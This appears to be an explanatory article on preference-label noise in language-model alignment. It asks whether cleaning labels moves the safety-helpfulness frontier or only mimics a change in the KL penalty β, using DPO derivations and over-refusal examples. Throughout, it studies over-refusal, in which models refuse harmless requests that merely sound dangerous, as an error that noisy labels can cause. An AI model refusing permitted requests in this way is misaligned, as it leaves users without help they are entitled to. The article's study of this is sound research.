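# Does cleaning preference labels improve alignment, or does it only act like a change in regularization?

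## How preference labels train a model, and how they go wrong

Preference training is a stage in building a language model where the model learns from comparisons. The developer takes a prompt, collects two answers, and has a person or another model mark the better one. The prompt, answers and label together make a preference pair. Many thousands of these pairs teach a model to be helpful, to refuse dangerous requests, and to recognize when to do each. A good share of the labels are wrong, or at least disputed. Developers can clean the labels, which takes effort and sometimes data, or change how closely the training follows them, which takes little more than another training run.

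### From a click to a label

Much of the research on bad labels uses HH-RLHF, a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how it was collected. Crowdworkers chatted with a language model and saw two possible answers at each turn. Workers on the helpfulness task picked the more helpful and honest answer. Workers on the "red-teaming" task tried to provoke the model into doing harm and picked the more harmful answer. Anthropic largely let workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, and did not filter workers by the accuracy of their labels. Workers could also rate the strength of each preference. The researchers dropped the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally.

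*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) includes one of the safety-related pairs. A user asks for a well-known singer's home address. One answer is "No. That would be illegal and unethical." The other gives an address and warns that it may be out of date. The label marks the refusal as better. On the red-teaming task, a worker would produce this label by choosing the answer with the address. A worker who briefly forgot which task was running would choose the refusal and produce the opposite label.

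### From labels to a reward

To train on such choices, developers turn them into scores. A reward r(x, y) is a number for the quality of answer y to prompt x, and the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952, links rewards to choices:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ is the sigmoid, which turns any number into a probability, and the margin is A's reward minus the other answer's. A margin of 0 gives A a 50% chance of being preferred, a margin of 1 gives it 73%, and a margin of 3 gives it 95%. Adding ten points to both rewards doesn't change the probability, because the margin stays the same.

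A reward model is a language model with an extra layer that outputs this single score. Training adjusts the model to make the recorded labels probable by minimizing −log σ(margin), where the margin is the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's. Wang and colleagues trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF, and the average margin on the singer pair was 9.16, which corresponds to a 99.99% chance that the refusal wins. The loss on that pair is about 0.0001, but it would be about 9.2 if the label were reversed. At a margin that large, one contrary label can add more loss than tens of thousands of correct ones, so even scattered errors keep the learned margins smaller.

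### From a reward to a model

The next step trains the language model itself to produce answers with high rewards, without letting it drift too far from where it started. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the standard objective as

maximize: average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π stands for the probabilities that the trained model gives to answers, and π_ref for those of the reference model, the model that preference training starts from. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far two sets of probabilities differ, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, the model could wander off to answers unlike any that the reward model learned from, where the scores mean little, or collapse onto a single high-scoring answer. The objective has an exact solution:

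π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose the reference model gives out the singer's address four times as often as it refuses, and the reward model scores the refusal 2 points higher. The odds of a refusal over the address then become ¼ × e^(2/β). When β is 1, the refusal is 1.8 times as likely as the address, and when β is 0.5, it is nearly 14 times as likely. When β is 4, the address is still more than twice as likely as the refusal, even though the reward model ranks the two correctly. Reward and β enter the formula only as a ratio, so halving every margin has exactly the same effect on the model as doubling β, and the dispute about cleaning starts from this equivalence.

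Rafailov and colleagues also found a way to skip the separate reward model. They solved the formula above for the reward, which gives r = β log(π / π_ref) + β log Z(x). Since Z(x) is the same for both answers, it drops out of the margin, and the Bradley-Terry loss becomes a loss on the language model directly:

loss = −log σ( β log [π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)] − β log [π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected)] )

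This is direct preference optimization, or DPO. At the first step the trained model and the reference model are identical, so the margin is 0 and the loss is 0.69. Each update raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, weighted by the probability that the model currently implies for the opposite label. Suppose that similar pairs have already brought the margin for refusing the singer request to 3. A correctly labeled copy of the pair now has a weight of 0.05, and a mislabeled copy has a weight of 0.95. Late in training, a wrong label can therefore have about twenty times the weight of a right one. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, by Huang, Zong and colleagues, points out that DPO also typically treats a pair that split the annotators the same as one they all agreed on.

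### Regularization

Regularization is anything that keeps a model from fitting its training data as closely as it could, and the penalty β is one example. *Provably Robust DPO* (Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) explains that a β near zero puts all the probability on the answer with the highest reward, while a β growing without limit gives back the reference model.

Label smoothing replaces a label such as "the refusal is better, 100% to 0%" with something like 90% to 10%. With hard labels, the loss keeps falling as the margin grows. With 90/10 labels, the loss on a pair is lowest at a margin of about 2.2, where the model gives the chosen answer a 90% chance, and rises beyond it. Dropout switches off a random share of the network's units at each training step so that the model cannot rely too heavily on any of them. Early stopping ends training before the loss has fallen as far as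 it can. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) bases its theory on short training runs because developers often limit the number of steps to keep the loss from falling that far. None of these methods requires knowing which labels are wrong.

### Three kinds of error

With random flips, each pair's label has the same probability ε of being reversed, which theorists assume is below one half. For example, a tired worker might hit the wrong button on the singer pair and mark the address as the better response. The worker would be just as likely to make that mistake on a pair about pancakes.

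Temperature noise grows as the two answers get closer in quality. Im and Li define it by a scale ω, where the label is correct with probability σ(true margin / ω). Suppose annotators compare two refusals of the singer request, one curt and one that suggests writing to the singer's agency. If the true margin is 0.2 and ω is 1, they mark the worse refusal as better 45% of the time. When they compare a refusal with an answer that gives the address, and the true margin is 4, they choose the worse answer 2% of the time. Raising ω to 2 increases these rates to 48% and 12%. At ω = 1, temperature noise is the Bradley-Terry model, so standard training already allows for it, and "error" is a strong word for it. Models that label data can produce a similar pattern. In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) simulate a reward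 model whose scores are slightly off, which mostly flips labels on pairs of similar quality.

The probability of a content-dependent error varies with the text of the prompt or the answers. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) write this probability as ρ(x) in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*. For example, annotators might prefer a refusal whenever a prompt sounds violent, even when a user asks how to kill a frozen program on a laptop. Their errors would all push the model toward refusing harmless requests, which is called over-refusal. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists other features that sway annotators, such as length and a confident tone. On some prompts ρ(x) can exceed one half, which cannot happen with temperature noise or with random flips at a rate below one half. Most labels on those prompts are then wrong, and collecting more of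 them reinforces the mistake.

### How many labels are wrong

Nobody has the true preference labels, so error rates have to be measured against a substitute. The figure of 20 to 40% that authors often quote comes from Gao and colleagues, who gathered rates from earlier work and define noise as disagreement with a ground truth, such as expert preferences. Their range combines rates for very different labelers on seven datasets. The only rate for human labels is 19 to 37%, for crowdworkers on MT-Bench, a set of test questions for chat models. The other rates are for AI labelers (15 to about 41%) and reward models (21 to 37%).

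One of two sources for the claim that over 25% of HH-RLHF is unreliable is *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?* (Yeh, Tao and colleagues, 2024), which compared the labels with eight publicly available reward models. On 26% of the pairs, at most three of the eight models agreed with the label (39% for harmlessness and 21% for helpfulness). However, when three annotators reread a sample, they judged both answers bad in many of the harmlessness pairs, so neither possible label was right. Where most of the annotators and all eight models disagreed with the label, plain human mistakes were the cause in 64% of cases.

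Wang and colleagues got their own 25% from ten reward models they had trained on HH-RLHF itself. On about a quarter of the pairs, the models' average margin went against the label. They checked the method on held-out pairs with GPT-4, which agreed with the original label on 16% of the 500 pairs with the lowest margins and 96% of the 500 with the highest. Near a margin of zero it agreed on 54%, which is hardly better than chance. Im and Li cite both works for the 25%, but the two methods don't necessarily flag the same pairs. Pan and colleagues ran Cleanlab, a tool that flags implausible labels, on the same dataset and found that it flagged 39%.

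Measuring how often human annotators agree with each other doesn't depend on a model, and by this measure safety labels range from fairly good to poor. In *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023), crowdworkers judged helpfulness and safety separately and disagreed about safety a third of the time. In *RMB* (2024), a benchmark for reward models, annotators who had a list of key features for each prompt disagreed about harmlessness only 14% of the time. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) and *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) provide a baseline from other tasks, the first from general instructions and the second from summaries.

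| Labels | Disagreement | Compared with | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 26% | Eight outside reward models | Yeh and colleagues |
| HH-RLHF | about 25% | Ten reward models trained on the same labels | Wang and colleagues |
| HH-RLHF | 39% | Cleanlab | Pan and colleagues |
| HH-RLHF, about 320 examples | about 37% | Anthropic researchers | Bai and colleagues |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 1.4% | Cleanlab | Pan and colleagues |
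| Safety only | 33% | Other crowdworkers | Dai and colleagues |
| Safety and helpfulness in one label | 38% | Other crowdworkers | Dai and colleagues |
| Harmlessness | 14% | Other annotators | *RMB* |
| General instructions | 27% | Other labelers | *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* |
| Summaries | 28% | Other labelers | *Learning to summarize from human feedback* |

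The rate at which two people disagree overstates how often each of them is wrong. If labelers err independently, they disagree only when exactly one of them errs, so a disagreement rate of 28% corresponds to an error rate of about 17% each. The summarization data are roughly consistent with this. Taking the majority of three labels raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, close to the 78% expected if labelers and researchers all erred independently at that rate. But figures of this kind have a margin of error of about three points, and disagreement doesn't reveal mistakes that all annotators share, such as preferring a refusal whenever a request sounds violent.

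### Three responses, and the question

Developers can handle bad labels by pruning, relabeling or correcting the loss. Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, describe cleaning as finding unreliable pairs and then treating them. Pruning removes the suspect pairs, which leaves less training data. Relabeling, or flipping, keeps the pairs but reverses their labels, which introduces an error wherever the original label was correct. Loss correction keeps the data unchanged and adjusts the training loss so that, on average, it equals the loss on error-free labels. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues do this for DPO, using a method that requires an estimate of the flip rate (the share of labels that are wrong).

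Wrong labels may lower the safety-helpfulness frontier, which is the best helpfulness a model can reach at each level of safety, or they may only change where the trained model lands on it. In the second case, a different β or another regularizer would help as much as any of the three responses.

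## What it means to move along a safety-helpfulness frontier or to move the frontier itself

A developer with a fixed set of preference pairs and a fixed training method can still produce many different models by changing two settings. One is β, the strength of the penalty for leaving the reference model. The other is λ (lambda), the weight on safety, which runs from 0 to 1. Zhang, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Bi-Factorial Preference Optimization*, describe training objectives that combine a helpfulness reward with a safety reward. The simplest combination is a weighted sum:

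maximize: average of [(1 − λ) × helpfulness reward + λ × safety reward] − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

In DPO, λ instead weights two losses, one on pairs labeled for helpfulness and one on pairs labeled for safety. Changing the proportions of the two datasets in the training mix has much the same effect, as Huang, Lin and colleagues explain in *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion* (2026).

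λ determines which answer training favors, and β determines how far the model moves toward it. Suppose that refusing to give out the singer's address scores 4 points higher on safety, while giving it out scores 2 points higher on helpfulness. The combined margin for refusing is 4λ − 2(1 − λ), or 6λ − 2. If λ is above one third, refusing has the higher combined reward, and lowering β makes the model more likely to refuse. If λ is below one third, lowering β makes the model more likely to give out the address.

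Each choice of β and λ gives one trained model, which is one point on a chart of safety against helpfulness. One point dominates another if it is at least as good on both axes and better on at least one. The safety-helpfulness frontier is the set of points that no other point dominates. For example, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDPO*, tested models on XSTest, a benchmark with 250 safe prompts, some of which sound dangerous, and 200 unsafe ones. A model trained with DPO on harmlessness labels refused 4% of the safe prompts and responded safely to 81.5% of the unsafe ones. A model trained with another method, SACPO, dominated it, refusing 2.4% of the safe prompts and responding safely to 86% of the unsafe ones. Their proposed method, SafeDPO, responded safely to every unsafe prompt but refused 12.4% of the safe ones, so neither SafeDPO nor SACPO dominates the other.

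Those models differ in method as well as in data, and isolating the effect of the labels requires keeping the method the same. A model can also be well inside its own frontier. If β is very high, for example, lowering it may make the model both safer and more helpful. A model that improves on both axes after cleaning may therefore just have had a badly chosen β before.

### Distance from the reference model

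Researchers who call something a change in regularization are usually thinking of a different curve, reward plotted against KL distance from the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues traced such curves in 22 training runs on a sentiment task, with β between 0.05 and 5 for DPO. They measured both quantities every 100 steps, because a slightly higher reward may not be worth a much larger distance. *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024) shows how preference pairs with flipped labels affect this curve at several values of β.

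KL distance measures how far a model has moved from the reference model, but not in which direction. A model that has learned to refuse almost everything and one that has learned to answer almost everything can be equally far away. If the reward combines safety and helpfulness in one number, they can also have the same reward. Two sets of labels could therefore give the same curve of reward against KL distance but different safety-helpfulness frontiers.

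The same β doesn't guarantee the same KL distance, either. *Generalized Preference Optimization* (2024) compares several training losses and finds that they all perform best at the same KL distance, but at different values of β. Clean and noisy labels can also lead to different distances at the same β, since wrong labels shrink the learned margins. The best β for one version of the data may therefore be a poor choice for the other. If β is too low, the model also risks what the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls over-optimization, where a higher learned reward no longer means better answers.

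### Refusal as classification

Treating refusal as a classification problem makes it easier to see what it takes to move the frontier. In the example below, which uses invented counts, a model gives each of 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests a danger score and refuses every request that scores above a threshold.

| Model | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
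| Starting model | 20 | 20 | 1.7 |
| Lower threshold | 10 | 34 | 1.7 |
| Higher threshold | 34 | 10 | 1.7 |
| Better discrimination | 10 | 10 | 2.6 |

Lowering the threshold prevents 10 harmful answers and adds 14 over-refusals. Raising it does the reverse. Neither change affects the danger scores, so the model is no better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. In the last row, the scores improve and both kinds of error fall by half.

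The last column comes from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to separate how well people can tell two things apart from how readily they say yes. It is

d′ = z(share of harmful requests refused) − z(share of harmless requests refused)

where z turns a share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. For the starting model, z(80%) is 0.84 and z(20%) is −0.84, which gives a d′ of 1.7. A second quantity, the criterion, is minus the average of the two z values. It is 0 for the starting model and −0.43 after lowering the threshold, and a lower criterion means a greater readiness to refuse.

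*System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) measured both quantities in 13 language models. It kept the requests fixed and varied the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message. In all 13 models, the criterion was lower when the prompt stressed refusing (0.30 on average) than when it stressed answering (0.55 on average). At the overall average d′ of about 2.4, a model with a criterion of 0.30 would refuse 81 of 100 harmful requests and 7 of 100 harmless ones, while a model with a criterion of 0.55 would refuse 74 and 4. More explicit instructions also lowered the criterion but had no significant effect on d′. The models differed greatly in d′, so something in how developers build them does affect discrimination, but the experiment didn't test whether preference labels contribute.

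Which requests a model refuses determines only part of its helpfulness. A refusal that suggests writing to the singer's agency is more useful than a curt one, and two models that refuse the same requests can differ widely in how well they answer the rest. Cleaner labels could move the frontier by improving those answers even if d′ stayed the same.

### The two hypotheses

Let F(s) be the highest helpfulness that any choice of β and λ can reach while keeping safety at s or above. This function is F_noisy for the original labels and F_clean for the cleaned labels.

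- Shift only: F_clean(s) = F_noisy(s) at every s. Cleaning may change the model that a particular β and λ produce, but other settings would do as well with the original labels.
- Limit: F_clean(s) > F_noisy(s) for at least one s. At that level of safety, no choice of β and λ can make up for the errors in the labels.

Under the limit hypothesis, the gap doesn't have to appear at every level of safety. Suppose the wrong labels all concern prompts that sound violent. They might not affect a developer who is content with 60% safety, but a developer who needs 99% might have to accept a lot of over-refusal. The comparison that matters in practice is the one at the developer's target level of safety.

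Cleaning can also move the frontier inward, a case neither hypothesis covers. This can happen when pruning removes good pairs along with bad ones. The frontiers for the cleaned and original labels can then cross, so that training on the cleaned labels gives a more helpful model at some levels of safety and a less helpful one at others.

Changing the data can in principle move the frontier. Huang and colleagues argue that most methods for balancing safety and helpfulness only trade one for the other along a fixed frontier, because the prompts limit what any answer can achieve. They rewrote prompts so that a good answer had to be both safe and informative. But this adds new information to the data, while cleaning mostly tries to restore information the data was already supposed to contain. Tuning results also give some reason to take seriously the hypothesis that cleaning only moves a model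 along the frontier. In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026), the results of different training configurations all lie near one downward-sloping line.

### The matched-curve test

To test whether cleaning labels moves the frontier or only moves models along it, one could train models from the same reference model on the same preference pairs, using either the original or the cleaned labels. Four values of β and five of λ would give 20 models for each set of labels. One would then measure safety and helpfulness on new prompts, find the frontier for each set of labels, and compare helpfulness at equal safety, using whichever settings work best for each set.

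Two models will rarely have exactly the same safety, but a developer can mix them to reach any safety level in between. If one model is 90% safe and another is 94% safe, sending half of all requests to each gives 92% safety and the average of their helpfulness. By varying the split, the developer can reach any point on the straight line between the two measured points.

Luck is harder to control for, because the best of 20 models scores highest partly by chance. Both versions therefore need the same number of runs, and the final comparison needs prompts that weren't used to choose the winners. Repeating runs with different random seeds shows how large a difference must be to stand out from chance variation. Over three seeds, Kim and colleagues found a standard error of 0.11 points for SafeDPO's helpfulness and 0.54 points for Safe RLHF's, on a scale where the reference model scores 0 and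 DPO on helpfulness labels scores 10. Small models need only modest compute for these runs. One SafeDPO run took 23 minutes on a machine with 16 GPUs, so 40 similar runs would take about 15 hours.

Researchers studying multi-objective training already draw such curves, mostly to compare methods. In *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) used a dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. For each of three methods and four starting models, they trained one model at each of five weights (0.2, 0.35, 0.5, 0.65 and 0.8), and two judge models scored the answers. Their own method, RACO, computes a separate update for each objective. When the two updates conflict, it adjusts the combined step toward one that helps both, and caps the correction so that no objective counts for more than its chosen weight. At high weights on harmlessness,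 RACO was slightly less harmless than its rivals but much more helpful. That result alone couldn't show whether RACO was a better method or just a more permissive one, but the curves over all five weights showed that it had the better trade-off. A test of labels would use the same design but hold the method fixed, change the labels, and vary β as well as λ.

Merging models can produce many points on a trade-off curve with less compute than training a model for each point. Liang, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*, trained four models: one on helpfulness labels, one on harmlessness labels, and one on a reversed copy of each set. Subtracting the weights of each reversed model from those of its counterpart gives one direction for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. Adding more or less of each direction to the starting model changes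 the balance in seconds, without retraining. The resulting curve is specific to this merging method, however, and training a separate model at each λ might give better trade-offs.

### Why one run or one score is not enough

Most comparisons of clean and noisy data train one model on each, which can be misleading, as results from Kim and colleagues show. They ran DPO on helpfulness labels, once with all the pairs and once without those where the preferred answer was unsafe. The removed labels weren't necessarily wrong, since an unsafe answer can be the more helpful one. Kim and colleagues also added a safety margin to the loss, which pushes safe answers further above unsafe ones and so works somewhat like a higher λ.

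| Data | Safety margin | Helpfulness | Safe answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 0 | 10.00 | 38.6% |
| All pairs | 10 | 9.18 | 51.6% |
| Filtered pairs | 0 | 9.04 | 50.5% |
| Filtered pairs | 10 | 8.82 | 62.1% |

Without the margin, filtering seems to raise safety by 12 percentage points and lower helpfulness by about one point. But training on the unfiltered data with a margin of 10 does just as well, which fits the shift-only hypothesis. With the same margin, training on the filtered data reaches 62% safety, higher than any run on the unfiltered data. The experiment doesn't show whether a larger margin would have brought the unfiltered runs to 62% at the same helpfulness, because it doesn't cover that part of the curve.

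A combined score hides the trade-off. Huang and colleagues built preference pairs by sampling answers to each prompt and picking a good one and a bad one. In one experiment, going from 16 samples to 64 raised the average of harmlessness and helpfulness from 69.7 to 72.0. Harmlessness fell from 99.8% to 97.5%, while helpfulness rose from 39.6% to 46.4%, so the model may only have moved along its frontier to a point with a higher average. *Beyond Compromise* (2026) traces curves over weights from 0.1 to 0.9, but its test with noisy rewards reports only the average reward, so that test can't distinguish between the two hypotheses.

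Win rates have the same problem. Chen and colleagues told their judge to put harmlessness before helpfulness, so a model could win more often just by becoming more cautious. Asking the judge only about helpfulness doesn't fully solve this. In tests by Kim and colleagues, GPT-5.1 rated SafeDPO more helpful than DPO trained on helpfulness labels in 84.5% of comparisons. The figure dropped to 62.1% when they kept only the comparisons in which both answers were safe, so much of the apparent advantage in helpfulness was an advantage in safety.

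### When the judge shares the cleaner's mistakes

Even a full set of curves can mislead if the same bias affects both the cleaning and the evaluation. Suppose a language model cleans the labels and marks refusal as the better response whenever a prompt sounds violent. In the invented example, training on the original labels produces the starting model, and training on the cleaned labels produces the one with the lower threshold. The same language model then judges both. Of the 100 harmless requests, 24 sound violent, so the judge classifies them as harmful. The starting model refuses 10 of these 24, and the model trained on cleaned labels refuses all of them.

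| Labels | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused | Harmful answers, according to the judge | Over-refusals, according to the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20 | 20 | 34 | 10 |
| Cleaned | 10 | 34 | 10 | 10 |

The model gives far fewer harmful answers but over-refuses more often. The judge misses the extra over-refusals, so the model appears better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Training at more values of β and λ wouldn't expose the mistake, because the judge would make the same error at every point.

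Judges favor models that resemble them. In *Preference Leakage* (2025), Li, Sun and colleagues trained small models on answers written by larger ones and had the larger ones judge the results. When GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 wrote the answers and judged the results, each gave the model trained on its own answers a win rate that was on average 24 to 28% above the mean of the two judges' rates for that model. With GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, the effect was close to zero. The small models learned by imitating answers, so the size of the effect may not carry over to cleaned preference labels.

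Scoring a model with nearly the same reward model used to train it can bias the result enough to reverse a ranking. Kim and colleagues scored helpfulness with a reward model almost identical to the one used to train Safe RLHF. Safe RLHF got 10 out of 10, and DPO trained on helpfulness labels got 4.9. With a different reward model, Safe RLHF got 4.2 and DPO got 10.

Human and model ratings can also reflect different definitions of helpfulness. GPT-4 rated the reference model 4.3 out of 10 for helpfulness and SafeDPO 8.1, and the share of answers it rated safe rose from 53% to 100%. Human annotators also found that safe answers rose, from 43% to 94%, but that helpful answers fell from 87% to 50%. Their instructions were to count an answer as helpful if it did what the user asked, even if that was harmful, while GPT-4 gave such answers very low helpfulness scores. The same change therefore looks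 like an outward move of the frontier by GPT-4's definition and a trade of helpfulness for safety by the annotators' definition. Measuring helpfulness only on harmless requests avoids this disagreement, as long as whoever cleans the labels doesn't also decide which requests are harmless.

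## Why random errors can act like stronger regularization

The case for the shift-only hypothesis is simplest with unlimited data. If annotators label every pair so many times that chance variation averages out, a sufficiently flexible reward model predicts that each answer wins with probability equal to its share of the labels. Errors can then affect training only by changing those shares. If they shrink every margin by the same factor, lowering β by that factor cancels their effect, and cleaning adds no further benefit. Temperature noise shrinks margins in exactly this way. Random flips do so only roughly, and in some cases the difference is enough to move the frontier.

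Real datasets are finite, which creates a separate problem. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), the scaling trend held when noise altered 33.6% of the labels, but theory predicts that trend only with more comparisons. The worked examples below and the steps introduced as derivations are new calculations from published formulas.

### Temperature noise and β

Under temperature noise, annotators prefer the better answer with probability σ(true margin / ω). The Bradley-Terry model sets the same probability equal to σ(learned margin), so the best fit is

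learned margin = true margin / ω

Since the trained model depends only on the ratio of reward to β, this has exactly the same effect as multiplying β by ω. In the singer example with β at 0.5, the trained model was nearly 14 times as likely to refuse as to give out the address. If ω is 2, the learned margin falls from 2 to 1, and the model is only 1.8 times as likely to refuse. Lowering β to 0.25 makes it nearly 14 times as likely again.

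The same holds for DPO. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (Kruzhilov, 2026) explains that DPO's β is the weight of the KL penalty divided by the scale of the annotators' noise, and that preference data can't separate the two. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) traces such a scale to annotators' biases. Each annotator compares the true quality of the two answers plus a personal bias toward each. If the differences in bias follow a logistic distribution, which looks much like a bell curve, the result is the Bradley-Terry model, and the spread of the biases only sets the unit of the reward. A hurried team of annotators whose biases vary twice as much as a careful team's would therefore produce the same set of possible models, but the developer would need half the β to get each one.

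Halving β takes some care because β also multiplies the size of each DPO update. Kruzhilov trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model at a fixed learning rate with four values of β. Lowering β from 0.01 to 0.002 moved the model further from the reference model, as expected, and raised the KL distance from 0.54 to 0.83 per token. But at the lowest value, 0.0005, the updates were so weak that the model barely moved. A higher learning rate can make up for much of this. A developer who retunes β has to compare the models' answers rather than their DPO losses, because the loss depends only on the product of β and the change in log-odds. Two runs with different values of β had nearly identical validation losses, but their KL distances differed by a factor of about three and their win rates on a chat benchmark by about 14 percentage points.

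### Noise in the safety labels only

Suppose a developer trains separate reward models on safety labels and helpfulness labels, and temperature noise affects only the safety labels. A short derivation shows that the noise has the same effect as lowering λ and changing β.

The combined margin for refusing to give out the singer's address was 6λ − 2, or 1 at λ = 0.5. If ω is 2 for safety, the learned safety margin falls from 4 to 2, and the combined margin becomes 2λ − 2(1 − λ), or 4λ − 2. This is zero at λ = 0.5, so training doesn't push the model toward either answer.

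Raising λ to two thirds gives a combined margin of two thirds. Lowering β by a third then restores the original ratio of margin to β. The same two changes work for every other prompt, because ω halves every safety margin. Noisy safety labels of this kind make a model less safe at the old settings but do not change the frontier.

The result is less exact if the developer uses DPO with a weighted sum of two losses. The best fit then averages the safety and helpfulness probabilities instead of adding the rewards. Temperature noise doesn't change all probabilities by the same factor, so different prompts may need different values of λ.

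### What random flips do to a preference

With random flips, an answer can win a comparison in two ways. Either the annotator preferred it and the label is intact, or the annotator preferred the other answer and the label was reversed by mistake. If P is the probability that annotators prefer the answer and ε is the flip rate, its share of the recorded labels is

(1 − ε) × P + ε × (1 − P) = ε + (1 − 2ε) × P

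In *ROPO*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) prove that the model with the lowest average DPO loss on flipped labels predicts exactly this probability. They do so by finding where the slope of the average loss for a single pair is zero. The prediction differs from the true probability by 2ε × |P − ½|, so the error is largest on the pairs where annotators agree the most. With a flip rate of 20%, a preference of 98% becomes 79%, and one of 55% becomes 53%.

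As long as ε is below one half, random flips keep each probability on the same side of 50% and don't change which probabilities are higher than others. They therefore make the model less confident about each pair without changing which answer it prefers, which is the main reason to think of them as regularization.

They are also equivalent to a familiar regularizer. Take a pair whose correct label says that the refusal is better. After random flips, the average loss is

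(1 − ε) × loss if the refusal is better + ε × loss if the address is better

This is also the loss for label smoothing, which changes the target probabilities for the correct and incorrect labels from 100% and 0% to 1 − ε and ε. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues write the loss of conservative DPO, a version of DPO with label smoothing, in the same form. With unlimited data, training on labels with 20% random flips is the same as training on the original labels with 80/20 smoothing.

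Label smoothing is a popular remedy for noisy labels, but it shrinks the learned margins, as the noise does. If a developer applies 90/10 smoothing to data with 20% flips, the combined rate is 0.2 + 0.1 − 2 × 0.2 × 0.1, or 26%, by a formula in the appendix of Liang and colleagues. For a pair on which annotators always agree, the best margin falls from 1.39 with the flips alone to 1.05 with smoothing added. Smoothing can't restore the margins that the flips removed, but it may still help when data are scarce and the model would otherwise memorize individual errors.

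### Large margins shrink the most

Random flips differ from a higher β, which divides every margin by the same number. With random flips, the divisor varies with the margin, as the table shows for a flip rate of 20%.

| True margin | Better answer preferred, without flips | Better answer preferred, with flips | Learned margin | Increase in β with the same effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 55% | 53% | 0.12 | 1.7 times |
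| 1 | 73% | 64% | 0.57 | 1.8 times |
| 2 | 88% | 73% | 0.99 | 2.0 times |
| 4 | 98% | 79% | 1.32 | 3.0 times |
| 8 | 99.97% | 79.98% | 1.39 | 5.8 times |

For small margins, the flips act almost exactly like dividing β by 1 − 2ε, which raises β by a factor of 1.67. Learned margins also can't exceed log(0.8 / 0.2), or 1.39, because no answer can win more than 80% of the recorded labels. This cap nearly erases the difference between the learned margins for a bad answer and a catastrophic one.

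This ceiling also gives a rough check on whether the errors in a real dataset are random flips. The ten reward models that Wang and colleagues trained on HH-RLHF gave the singer pair an average margin of 9.16. If every label had a 20% chance of being reversed, an ideal fit could not produce a margin that large. Reward models trained on limited data can be overconfident, so the check isn't conclusive, but it suggests that the errors in HH-RLHF are concentrated on some kinds of pairs and rare on others.

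### Methods for which flips are exactly a change in β

The uneven shrinking comes from the Bradley-Terry model, which turns probabilities into log-odds. Random flips pull every probability toward one half by the same factor, 1 − 2ε, but log-odds stretch the scale near 0% and 100%. A method that uses the probabilities directly avoids this uneven shrinking.

One such method is identity preference optimization, or IPO, which Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, propose as an alternative to DPO. Let h be the amount by which training has raised the log-odds of the chosen answer over the rejected one. IPO minimizes

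loss = (h − 1 / (2β))²

If annotators prefer an answer with probability P, the average IPO loss is lowest at h = (2P − 1) / (2β). Randomly flipping a fraction ε of the labels turns 2P − 1 into (1 − 2ε)(2P − 1), which has the same effect as dividing β by 1 − 2ε. By this derivation, a flip rate of 20% is equivalent to multiplying β by 1.67 on every pair, whatever its margin. The two average losses differ only by a constant, so the result also holds for a model that can't fit all the preferences. With unlimited data, lowering β therefore gives an IPO user the same benefit as removing random flips.

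Shoham, Avidor and Israel (2021), in *An Exploration into why Output Regularization Mitigates Label Noise*, prove a more general result for classifiers with symmetric losses, which add up to a constant over all possible labels. With these losses, random label errors weaken the training signal but not the regularizer, which doesn't depend on the labels. For two classes, this is equivalent to multiplying the regularizer's weight by 1 / (1 − 2ε). The square loss fits the theory because it splits into a symmetric loss and a quadratic regularizer. The logistic loss used in DPO isn't symmetric. Shoham and colleagues show only that similar losses become robust to label noise as regularization grows very strong and the outputs shrink toward zero. That agrees with the table, where the smallest margins come closest to a uniform change in β.

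The equivalence also holds for a method that doesn't use rewards. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) trains a model to predict which of two answers people prefer, then searches for a language model whose answers no other model's answers would beat on average. Flips shrink every model's average advantage over another by the same factor, so the search still finds the same language model. If the method includes a KL penalty, flips have exactly the same effect as a larger penalty.

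### Where no single β works

With DPO or a Bradley-Terry reward model, anyone who retunes β after random flips has to choose which margins to restore. Suppose refusing the singer request now has a true margin of 4, and the reference model still gives out the address four times as often as it refuses. A second prompt asks for a pancake recipe. The better of its two answers has a true margin of 1, and the reference model gives both equally often.

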